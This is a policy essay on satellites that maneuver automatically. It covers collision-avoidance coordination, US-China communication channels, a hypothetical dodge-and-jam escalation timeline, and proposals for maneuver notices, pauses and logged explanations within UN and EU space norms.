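For an ordinary conjunction, the US military sends a message to the operator. The Commerce Department is preparing to take over this service's users from the Defense Department, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS Implements Program Increment 1.2* (2025). The process slows when two operators have to agree on who will move. NASA says they do this through calls and emails, and that a maneuver may take several days to plan and carry out.

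Operators also need to know how to contact each other. Josef Koller, then head of space safety for Amazon's satellite constellation, estimated in 2025 that about 1,500 working satellites passed through its orbits and that Amazon had contact details for only half of them. When his team phoned the operator of a Korean satellite, the person who answered said they hadn't ordered anything from Amazon. A manager at the Chinese company GalaxySpace also complained of not knowing whom to call, according to The Space Review's *Opening lines of communications for space safety*.

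Warnings between governments are less reliable. US Space Command sends emergency warnings to a Chinese contact point that seldom answers. NASA and the Chinese space agency have communicated through what Alvin Drew, NASA's director of space sustainability, called "emails and dropboxes". A US law, the Wolf Amendment, restricts most direct dealings between the two agencies. Messages sent through foreign ministries can take months, as China's 2021 complaint about Starlink did.

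The United States and Russia have an older agreement for the most dangerous case. In 1971, Washington and Moscow promised to notify each other immediately of signs of interference with missile-warning systems if it could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement has no end date, but it doesn't cover ordinary close approaches, and China isn't a party to it.

There has been one encouraging exchange with China. Drew told a conference in Sydney on October 2, 2025, that the Chinese agency had contacted NASA the day before about a conjunction between their satellites, recommended that NASA hold still, and offered to maneuver. He said the agency had never done this before. *China reached out to NASA to avoid a potential satellite collision* and The Space Review report his remarks. Drew is a good source for the message because his own agency received it, but neither article reports whether the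 Chinese satellite then moved.

NASA had been sending China similar messages for years, often without a reply. In one case, China maneuvered after NASA had asked it not to. An unacknowledged warning can be worse than none if the sender plans its own burn assuming the other satellite won't maneuver.

### A hotline for AI incidents

The United States and China have also promised each other a channel for AI incidents, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence" incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' late-September announcements. Nearly two months later, there was no public sign that anyone was staffing the channel.

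On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides had agreed to establish a direct channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That added little to the September announcement. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that a week later, public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. After returning home, Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

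Bessent also said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A longer quotation in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) adds that AI shouldn't be autonomous for "major military actions". One satellite following another probably wouldn't count as a major military action. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported Xi as saying only that the two countries should keep AI under human control.

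The planned US-China channel for AI incidents may not suit satellites. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, experts suggested it might handle AI agents breaking into websites, or an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. One said the governments would have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. If they required serious harm, a satellite slowly approaching another wouldn't qualify until it was too late to talk. The word "AI" is also a problem, because most automatic maneuvers follow fixed rules. An officer who sees an unexplained burn should be able to call without first finding out whether a learned model chose it.

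A separate line for unexplained maneuvers would avoid both problems, but China might suspect its purpose. At the first government talks on AI, in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI and turned to US export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, who was US national security advisor at the time of the talks, told the newspaper that Chinese officials tend to see American proposals to limit a capability as a trap.

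### Eighty hours, then fifteen minutes

In this hypothetical timeline, Country A has a missile-warning satellite in geostationary orbit. Country B's inspector satellite, 100 kilometers behind it, drops into an orbit 2.5 kilometers lower and drifts toward it at about one kilometer an hour. If nobody reacted, the inspector would pass about 2.5 kilometers beneath Country A's satellite.

But A's satellite has a standing instruction to move away from anything that comes within 20 kilometers, and B's inspector has a standing instruction to keep pace with its target. A also has a bodyguard satellite programmed to jam anything that follows the first satellite after it moves away. In this scenario, it takes five minutes to reach a satellite's own duty controller, 30 minutes to reach a senior commander, and two hours to reach an official in the other government.

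| Time | What happens | Time until the next step | Could consultation still change the outcome? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 hours before the dodge | The inspector starts drifting from 100 km away | 50 hours | Yes. B could explain the visit or agree to stop farther away. |
| 30 hours before | The inspector is 50 km away | 30 hours | Yes, but A and B need to start talking before the last two hours. |
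| The dodge | At 20 km, A's satellite automatically slows by 20 cm/s to move away | 5 minutes | No. A's own controller is only just hearing about it. |
| 5 minutes after | The inspector automatically makes the same burn | 10 minutes | Only if the two duty controllers have a direct line |
| 15 minutes after | A's bodyguard automatically jams the inspector's command link | Depends on B | Too late to stop the jamming, but a call could stop B from retaliating |

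A and B had more than three days to talk, but their governments couldn't talk during the 15 minutes that followed. The orbits didn't require such speed. When A's satellite dodged, the inspector was still about 20 hours from passing beneath it, so A could have called B and waited several hours for an answer. The jamming also cut B's controllers off from the inspector, so they could no longer order it to turn back.

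The dodge could easily look like an approach. To get away from an inspector behind it, A's satellite has to slow down and drop into a lower, quicker orbit. But for almost three hours after the burn, it falls back toward the inspector, by up to 1.3 kilometers. It takes nearly five hours to get ahead of where it would have been without the burn, and after 12 hours it is 26 kilometers ahead. If the inspector's software measured only distance, it would register the dodge as a move toward the inspector.

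### Announcing reactions in advance

A could have told B months earlier that its missile-warning satellites move away from anything within 20 kilometers. B could then have programmed its inspector to stop 30 kilometers away. Foreign ministries have time to exchange a notice like that, but it helps only if it reaches the engineers who write the other side's software.

When a civil operator declares that its satellite is in autonomous mode, neighboring operators can plan around it. A military operator also has to persuade a rival that an automatic reaction isn't the start of an attack, so its notice should include what the satellite won't do. For example, it might promise that its satellite will only move away from an approaching satellite, and that none of its other satellites will jam or approach that satellite without an officer's approval.

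As with a civil declaration, disclosing the trigger would let B set off the reaction at will. A could instead announce a range, such as "between 20 and 50 kilometers", so that an honest visitor would know to stay more than 50 kilometers away but a hostile one wouldn't know exactly where the reaction starts.

B might also object that A was claiming territory, which the Outer Space Treaty prohibits. "We will move away if you come within 20 kilometers" is different from "you may not come within 20 kilometers", but the difference would shrink if A's satellites started jamming approaching satellites at that distance. Operators also often keep several geostationary satellites within a few tens of kilometers of each other, so a harmless neighbor could set off a 50-kilometer trigger.

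### Making the software wait

A pause after each automatic reaction would give people time to catch up. In the timeline, the inspector would have had to wait before following, so the bodyguard would have had nothing to react to.

Waiting in orbit isn't the same as standing still. If the inspector had coasted for six hours after the dodge, it would have drifted six kilometers forward while A's satellite gained only two, so the gap would have shrunk from 20 kilometers to 16. After 12 hours, it would have grown to 34:

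20 − 12 + 26 = 34 km

A six-hour pause would therefore have ended with the satellites closer together and both governments more nervous. Twelve hours would have been enough for the satellites to move apart and for the governments to talk. A satellite that was only there to inspect would lose little by waiting, since it could then match its target's drift with a burn of about the same size.

A workable rule might be that for 12 hours after an automatic dodge, software on either side would need a person's approval to jam anything or make a burn that brings the satellites closer over the next day. It could still dodge debris or make burns that increase the distance without approval. Burns have to be judged over a full day because, as A's dodge showed, a burn that increases the distance by the next day may first reduce it.

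An attacker could ignore the rule, but A's satellite could still move away while A's officers decided what else to do. Abuse by the defender may be more likely. A could make a small "automatic" dodge every 12 hours and indefinitely prevent lawful inspectors from following. The rule would need a limit, perhaps one pause a week for each pair of satellites, and both sides would have to agree on what starts a pause.

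Starlink's practice of taking over responsibility late in an encounter is similar to the pause, but in civil operations. SpaceX told the FCC that this practice lets both operators fly safely without contacting each other whenever one of them moves. But taking turns can be unfair if the deadlines aren't agreed in advance. Hejduk and colleagues point out that if one operator has to commit to a maneuver 24 hours before the closest approach and the other only 12, the second can wait and never have to move.

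### Letting the machines consult

Ormsbee doesn't describe how his "instantaneous consultations" between machines would work, but NASA and SpaceX have tested something close to them.

The test arose from a problem with the launch of Starling, NASA's group of four small satellites that plan their own maneuvers. NASA found that the rocket would deliver them into the middle of the Starlink constellation. It persuaded the launch company to raise the orbit somewhat, but Starling still came near some Starlink satellites. Because both fleets maneuvered automatically, two satellites trying to avoid each other could move into each other's path.

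Hejduk and colleagues designed a shared computer on the ground for them. Each operator sends it a planned path, and within a minute the computer checks that path against the other operators' plans. An operator can mark a path as an idea it is exploring, as one it will adopt if the check finds no serious risk, or as one it intends to fly regardless. If two satellites will pass too close, the encounter appears on a shared board with one of three labels:

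- **None:** neither operator has taken a position.
- **Claimed:** one operator will move and will soon send a new path, so the other should hold course.
- **Refused:** an operator won't move, perhaps because its thruster has failed, it has too little time, or it considers the risk too low.

The designers considered letting the computer reject any new path that created a serious risk. But this would have put the burden on whichever operator updated its path last, and operators could have avoided it by updating less often. More complex rules would have required companies to reveal private details about their satellites, and countries to accept orders from one authority. So the designers let operators volunteer and left each country's licensing agency to check the records afterward.

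The computer was originally going to run on NASA software for keeping drones apart, but SpaceX built the screening service instead. NASA reports that Starling used the service to accept responsibility for a close approach with a Starlink satellite, then autonomously planned and flew a maneuver that resolved the encounter. ISS Tracker's *Making multiple breakthroughs in spacecraft swarms* quotes a NASA program manager who calls this the first demonstration of its kind between two different types of spacecraft.

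The result is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because NASA's account doesn't give the number of attempts, the failures or the response times. Under the cautious 2023 plan, engineers would lower the risk threshold so that harmless passes triggered the system, watch it with "kill switches" at hand, and handle any serious conjunction themselves. A few successes under those conditions show that two fleets can agree on who moves, but not how reliably a dozen operators would do so on a busy day.

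The system also needs operators who take part honestly. In *SpaceX: 148,696 Starlink collision maneuvers in 6 months*, de Selding reports SpaceX's complaint that some operators give wrong positions for their satellites or none at all. According to SmallSat News (2026), Stargaze can warn other operators of an unannounced maneuver within minutes. That isn't consultation, because the operator that moved hasn't told anyone what it will do next.

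A military version would be harder because Starling and Starlink were both meant to stay apart, while B's inspector was there to get close. A "claimed" message would reveal that A's satellite was about to move, and the inspector would follow. The machines would also need to exchange promises, such as "I am moving away, and will stop when we are 40 kilometers apart" and "I will not follow for 12 hours". Such messages could have prevented the jamming in the timeline. But either country could lie in them, and an enemy could forge them unless the two countries had agreed on codes beforehand. There is also no licensing agency that could inspect both armed forces' records.

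Even if satellites exchanged accurate information, they could only agree within limits people had set. The Starling satellites could settle which spacecraft would move, but governments would still have to discuss why B was interested in a missile-warning satellite, because B's software couldn't explain that.

### Explaining a maneuver afterward

A good explanation within the first two hours could still stop B from retaliating for the jamming. One that arrives months later is useful only for legal or historical purposes. To explain quickly, A has to know why its own satellite acted, which depends on what the satellite recorded.

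*Decisions without deciders*, an August 2026 essay in The Space Review, argues that logs usually show what a system did but not what it weighed. The essay is mainly about software that allocates bandwidth, imagery and weapons, but the three records it recommends would also suit a maneuver. They might look like this for A's dodge.

| Record | Possible entry | What it would give away | Could B check it? |
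| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the satellite observed, and how confident it was | Object 20 km behind, give or take 200 m, closing at 1 km/h | How well A's sensors work | Largely, against the inspector's own log |
| The options and their scores | Move away 0.7, ask a controller 0.5, hold course 0.2 | What A fears and which responses it has ready | No |
| The model version | Version 4.2, loaded March 3 | Whether a weakness B has found is still there | No |

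The first record helps investigators distinguish a bad decision from a reasonable one based on bad data. The second lets them judge the choice against its alternatives, and the third identifies the software that made it. The essay also recommends that contracts require a record of the authority behind each decision. For the dodge, that record would include the name of the commander who approved the 20-kilometer rule and the date of approval.

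If a fixed rule caused the dodge, A can explain in one sentence that the inspector came within 20 kilometers. If a learned model caused it, A would do better to admit that it can't fully explain the choice and share what the satellite observed. Having a second model write an explanation would, according to the essay, produce a plausible account rather than a true one.

A probably wouldn't hand over all three records, since each would help B plan its next approach. It might share a rounded version of the first, such as "about 20 kilometers," because B already knows where its own inspector was and the rounded figure reveals much less about A's sensors than the full entry does. A would find the scores hardest to share, particularly if they showed that its software had also considered jamming.

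B would have its own reason to doubt the log, since A could have rewritten it. A could reduce this doubt by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each record soon after the satellite makes it. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the record, and changing even one digit of the record would change the code. If A first added random characters to each record, B couldn't work out the contents by guessing. A could later reveal the satellite's observations and let B check them against their fingerprints, while keeping the scores secret.

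A could still cheat by writing two versions, publishing a fingerprint for each, and revealing the more flattering one. Publishing exactly one set of fingerprints every hour, whether or not anything had happened, would prevent that and also keep B from learning which hours were eventful. But a fingerprint can't show that a record was true when A wrote it, so B would trust the measurements it could compare with its own and discount the rest. If both logs showed the inspector 20 kilometers away when A's satellite moved, B would at least know that the distance rule could explain the maneuver.

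## Are governments writing autonomy into new space norms?

A norm of explaining satellites' automatic maneuvers would need many more governments than the two in a bilateral agreement. The obvious place to build one is a UN working group on preventing an arms race in outer space, which has until mid-2028 to make recommendations to the General Assembly. Governments show little sign of using the group to deal with autonomy.

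In *Visionary Versus Reactionary*, a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Bratu and Azcárate Ortega (2025) found that the UN's space security forums had yet to address AI explicitly. They suggested that the working group discuss AI and cover it in the group's final report. A year later, the proposals before the group still concentrated on older problems, such as missile tests and uncoordinated approaches.

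### From procedure to draft wording

The General Assembly created the working group in December 2024 by merging two planned groups, one to develop voluntary norms and the other to pursue a binding treaty. *The Next Space Security Norm* (Dickey, 2024) describes the same split in an earlier group, which ended in 2023 without an agreed report. Russia and China wanted to discuss only a binding ban on weapons in orbit, while most other participants preferred to start with norms.

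The new group spent its first session, in April 2025, arguing about procedure. States couldn't agree on an agenda or on whether outside organizations could attend, and they held part of the meeting in private. Russia reportedly kept raising procedural objections, Raju writes in *Space security governance* (2026), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook. In July 2025 the group adopted an agenda, agreed that outside organizations could attend if no state objected, and began to discuss space.

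By the third session, on July 6–10, 2026, participants were offering draft wording. *Concrete Measures and Language on Addressing Space Threats* (2026), from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, summarizes papers by Canada and Pakistan and adds its own proposals. The Philippine Space Agency published a summary of the Philippines' position. The Secure World Foundation's *Statement to the Open-ended Working Group* (2026) lists voluntary measures that states could adopt. None of these documents mentions AI, autonomy or human control.

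| Who | Proposal | Would it matter that software chose the maneuver? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Canada | Explore turning the norm against destructive missile tests into a treaty | No |
| Pakistan | Treaty obligations and voluntary norms on force, intentional damage and uncoordinated proximity operations | Perhaps, because "intentional" is harder to judge |
| VCDNP | Objects released from a spacecraft should not endanger other spacecraft, and lasers should not harm their sensors | No |
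| Philippines | Timely notice of "aerospace flight activities" as part of due regard | Yes, if this includes maneuvers in orbit |
| Secure World Foundation | Notice of launches, maneuvers and close approaches "where possible" | Yes |

Most of these proposals concern effects, so they would apply to autonomous satellites without mentioning them. The proposals for advance notice are the exception. The Philippines is probably concerned mainly with rockets, since debris from Chinese launches has kept falling in its waters despite the two countries' 2023 agreement on launch notices. Secure World Foundation's wording covers maneuvers, but its qualifier "where possible" could exempt the automatic burns that nearby operators find hardest to predict. A better norm would ask operators to give notice of each planned maneuver and, where software reacts by itself, to describe the kind of reaction to expect.

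States wouldn't need a new treaty to give that notice. In Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty, they already agreed to inform the UN secretary-general about their space activities as far as feasible and practicable. Secure World Foundation points out that the UN then passes the information on to other governments, which wouldn't happen if a state only posted it on a national website. This route would work for reporting a satellite's standing limits, but it would be far too slow for reporting whether automatic avoidance is on that day.

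The UN's Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, which adopted the 2019 guidelines, handles civil traffic separately. In one meeting of its 2026 session, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, 69th session*, Ghana described using AI for work such as flood management, and Slovenia wanted the legal subcommittee to keep collecting information on space traffic law and policy. That work would be a natural place to settle which one should move when two automatic satellites meet, though Slovenia didn't raise the question.

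### Space and AI on separate tracks

The General Assembly began a separate process on military AI with resolution 79/239, also in December 2024. The resolution lists miscalculation, escalation and a lower threshold for conflict among the possible dangers. All three could result if one satellite automatically dodged and another automatically pursued it.

The UN secretary-general's July 2025 report, *Current developments in science and technology*, covers autonomy and space technology in separate sections. The section on AI and autonomy cites the resolution and a follow-up report on governments' views, A/80/78, but never mentions satellites. The next section describes uncrewed systems as operating in the "aerial, ground and maritime domains", although almost every satellite is uncrewed.

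Bratu and Azcárate Ortega found the same gap in both space law and AI governance. The space treaties don't mention AI. The European Union's AI Act doesn't address AI in orbit, and it exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. A UN advisory body's 2024 report on governing AI doesn't discuss space.

An automatic maneuver near a military satellite could therefore fall to the committee in Vienna as a traffic problem, to the working group as a security problem, or to the military AI track, so each has a plausible reason to leave it to the others.

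Adding "AI" to the working group's agenda might not fix this, because definitions of AI differ. Bratu and Azcárate Ortega's category of "narrow AI" includes systems that follow explicit rules written by people. The EU's definition requires a system that "infers" how to produce its outputs, which a simple threshold arguably doesn't do. A Brazilian bill covers systems based on machine learning, logic or both. So Starlink's collision avoidance might count as AI under the Brazilian bill but not under the EU's definition. A norm covering maneuvers "that no person individually approved" would avoid the problem.

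### What UNIDIR's experts recommend

Bratu and Azcárate Ortega illustrate the risks with four invented cases, which show what could go wrong but not how likely it is. In the collision-avoidance case, an AI system malfunctions, misjudges the path of some debris and moves its satellite into another one. The malfunction might be an accident, but they warn that an attacker could cause it by feeding the system false data. The attacker could in effect steer one country's satellite at another's. The first country would then have to explain a maneuver it hadn't intended, and it would be wrong if it honestly said that the satellite was avoiding debris.

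They think amending the main space treaties would be politically and practically difficult, and prefer rules that governments can revise as they learn. One method is a "regulatory sandbox", in which regulators relax some rules while companies test a new system under supervision. Britain funded one in 2024 for three companies working on proximity operations. A sandbox for automatic avoidance seems particularly worthwhile, because a company testing only its own fleet can't discover how its satellites will interact with another company's.

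UNIDIR returned to the subject at a conference in September 2025. *2025 Outer Space Security Conference Report* (Mai and Mathe, 2025) says panellists called for AI systems that others can audit, prior notice of activities, and human oversight of critical operations "such as collision avoidance". Such oversight could mean setting limits and watching the results, which is sensible. But the report also calls for "human-in-the-loop oversight", which in its usual sense would require a person to approve each maneuver, or about 1,100 approvals a day for Starlink.

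The panel's advice doesn't add much independent support to UNIDIR's report, because Bratu was one of the panel's four members and another, Laetitia Cesari, had given feedback on the report before publication. Officials from Brazil, Britain, China, Russia and the EU sat on a different panel, which debated treaties and voluntary norms. The summary of their discussion doesn't mention AI. A winning entry in the conference's youth video competition was more relevant, as it was about a near miss between two huge constellations in 2050.

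### What the major powers want

The United States has become more hostile to the UN process. In late 2025, it and Israel were the only countries to vote against the General Assembly's annual resolution on preventing an arms race in space. The United States said it voted no because the resolution mentioned a draft treaty by Russia and China, which it called "a failure". It has long objected that the draft doesn't properly define a space weapon and offers no good way to verify compliance.

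Raju also describes American plans that could make the United States wary of limits on automation. A Space Force planning document from April 2025 sets out options for offensive action in orbit. The Golden Dome missile shield is meant to include interceptors in space, which would be the first weapons any state has openly deployed there. Because there is so little time to intercept a rising missile, the United States is unlikely to accept a norm that requires separate human approval for each shot.

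China presents itself as a supporter of the UN process. Its November 2025 white paper on arms control calls the UN the main platform for governing space and claims that China notifies other states about its space activities and sends collision alerts. One documented example is the message it sent NASA that autumn, asking the agency not to maneuver. The white paper also objects to companies using space activities to intervene in other countries' wars, which probably refers to SpaceX's support for Ukraine. China may therefore be more interested in limiting private American fleets than its own military satellites. Its 2021 complaint that a Starlink satellite's "manoeuvre strategy was unknown" was close to a request that operators declare when a satellite is in autonomous mode.

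Russia wants a binding treaty too, and has warned that Golden Dome could lead it to expand its nuclear arsenal. The treaty it drafted with China defines a weapon in space as an object "produced or converted" to damage or disrupt others. That definition applies whether an officer or a program starts the attack. Autonomy could still make the rule harder to enforce, because a software update might be enough to "convert" a repair satellite, and inspectors on the ground would not see the change.

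European governments have moved toward counterspace weapons while still supporting norms. Britain's 2025 defense review suggests investing in counterspace systems on the ground and in orbit. France's November 2025 strategy provides for capabilities to "disrupt, degrade or even neutralise" those of an adversary, to be used gradually and proportionately. Germany published a strategy the same month that combines diplomacy with military deterrence. Raju, describing European policy, uses "autonomy" to mean independence from American suppliers. She mentions no rule in any of these countries' plans on when software may act without a person.

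### The proposed EU Space Act

The European Commission's proposed Space Act could affect civil satellites sooner than any UN norm. The Commission published it in June 2025, and it was still going through the EU's approval process at the end of that year. It would apply to anyone based in the EU or seeking to conduct space activities there, including large American operators such as SpaceX.

The draft would require operators to have collision avoidance measures, and it has special rules for very large constellations. Raju's summary mentions no separate rule for automatic avoidance. A general requirement would still apply to an automatic system, and a regulator could ask how it worked, but other operators wouldn't necessarily find out. They would benefit more if the law also required each operator to publish its satellites' limits and say who gives way.

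Adding such a rule would probably meet resistance. The US State Department has complained of "unacceptable regulatory burdens" on American companies and demanded that the EU remove the provisions the department considers trade barriers. SpaceX called some requirements "incorrect, inflexible, or infeasible". European companies have also objected to the cost of compliance and the timetable. A short declaration should take SpaceX little effort, but it might not want European regulators to decide the contents.

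### Four tests for a new norm

Dickey, then an analyst at the Aerospace Corporation, proposed four tests for choosing the next space security norm. The norm should be *feasible*, meaning that the states concerned expect to gain more than they lose. It should be *observable*, so that others can tell when someone breaks it and who did. It should be *understandable* without a lawyer's help. It should also be *relevant* to security in peacetime or a crisis. She judges relevance by whether the norm fits the Pentagon's five tenets of responsible behavior.

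The last test is specific to the United States because she was advising the US government, and another country might choose a different one. She also gives extra weight to ideas already under discussion. She went through nearly 200 documents from the 2022–23 working group and counted how many states supported each proposal. Almost 40 states opposed deliberately creating debris, and at least 33, including Russia, brought up consent when discussing physical contact between satellites or debris removal.

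One idea she lists as worth investigating is a norm against proximity operations that "force a maneuver" by another satellite. This wording doesn't account for autonomy, so a satellite's owner could change what the norm prohibits. If the satellite dodges automatically when another comes within 20 kilometers, an approaching satellite breaks the norm at 19 kilometers. The owner could extend the forbidden zone to 200 kilometers by changing one setting, and the approaching satellite's operator might not know.

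Dickey didn't assess the three remedies for autonomous satellites, but her tests can be applied to them.

| | Declaring an autonomous mode | Human authorization of counterspace actions | Explaining an automatic maneuver |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feasible? | Yes for civil satellites, doubtful for military ones | Only for destructive attacks | Yes, if states explain only when asked |
| Observable? | Mostly | No | Mostly |
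| Understandable? | Yes, if it avoids the term "AI" | Only if it is narrow | Yes, once states agree on who may ask and how soon they get an answer |
| Relevant? | Yes | Partly | Yes |

A declaration would be a small burden for a civil operator, and regulators could require it through licenses without waiting for the UN. Armed forces have more to lose and might accept only a very short one. Dickey found that well over 30 states favored better transparency and communication, and both the United States and China supported sharing tracking data and space policies. That is a start, though it isn't the same as support for disclosing how a satellite reacts.

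Other operators could check most of a declaration, but not whether software chose a particular burn. A declaration also fits two of the Pentagon's tenets, on notifications and on safe separation. However, because most automatic maneuvers are civil, the working group might send the idea to Vienna as a safety matter.

Human authorization does worst on observability, because outsiders can't tell whether anyone approved an attack. Dickey warns that states won't support a norm if they fear that rivals will gain an advantage by secretly breaking it. This is less of a concern for a promise that covers only attacks that destroy satellites than for one that also covers jamming or missile defense, because a state would gain little by secretly letting software decide whether to destroy a satellite.

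The narrow version, "national leaders must approve each attack that would destroy a satellite", is also easier to understand and leaves much less to argue about. States have argued for decades about what counts as a space weapon, and even the Outer Space Treaty's term "harmful interference" varies between languages. According to Mai and Mathe, the French text uses a word closer to "disturbance" and the Spanish text one closer to "obstacle".

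It is only partly relevant because Dickey leaves out wartime, when most deliberate attacks on satellites would occur. The norm would still help prevent a program from starting a war by mistake during a crisis. It could also build on what Trump and Xi reportedly agreed about military AI, though what they agreed was too general to show whether either leader would accept a specific rule for space.

Explaining maneuvers afterward looks feasible if it is done only when another state asks. SpaceX couldn't sensibly notify foreign governments of every Starlink avoidance maneuver, but if one in a thousand prompted a question, it would answer about one a day. Dickey counted only 14 states that mentioned contact points or direct channels for space security. She thinks such ideas have less momentum than the popular ones but also face fewer obstacles. The main difficulty is that someone has to pay for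 staff to answer questions, while a promise not to create debris mostly requires restraint.

Everyone concerned would know whether an answer had arrived, but it would be harder to check whether it was true. The state that asked could compare the answer with its own tracking data. However, if an attacker had planted false data, the explaining state might itself have been deceived. Treating the first answer as provisional would help, as would letting the explaining state correct it later without penalty.

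A norm that required an explanation for any approach within a set distance would lead to what Dickey describes as endless debates over who got too close to whom. A simpler norm would let a state ask for an explanation whenever another country's maneuver had brought a satellite closer to one of its own or made one of its own move. The two governments might agree to give a first reply within two hours in a crisis and within a few days otherwise. They would also need to limit the number of requests, or one side could use them to probe how the other's satellites react.
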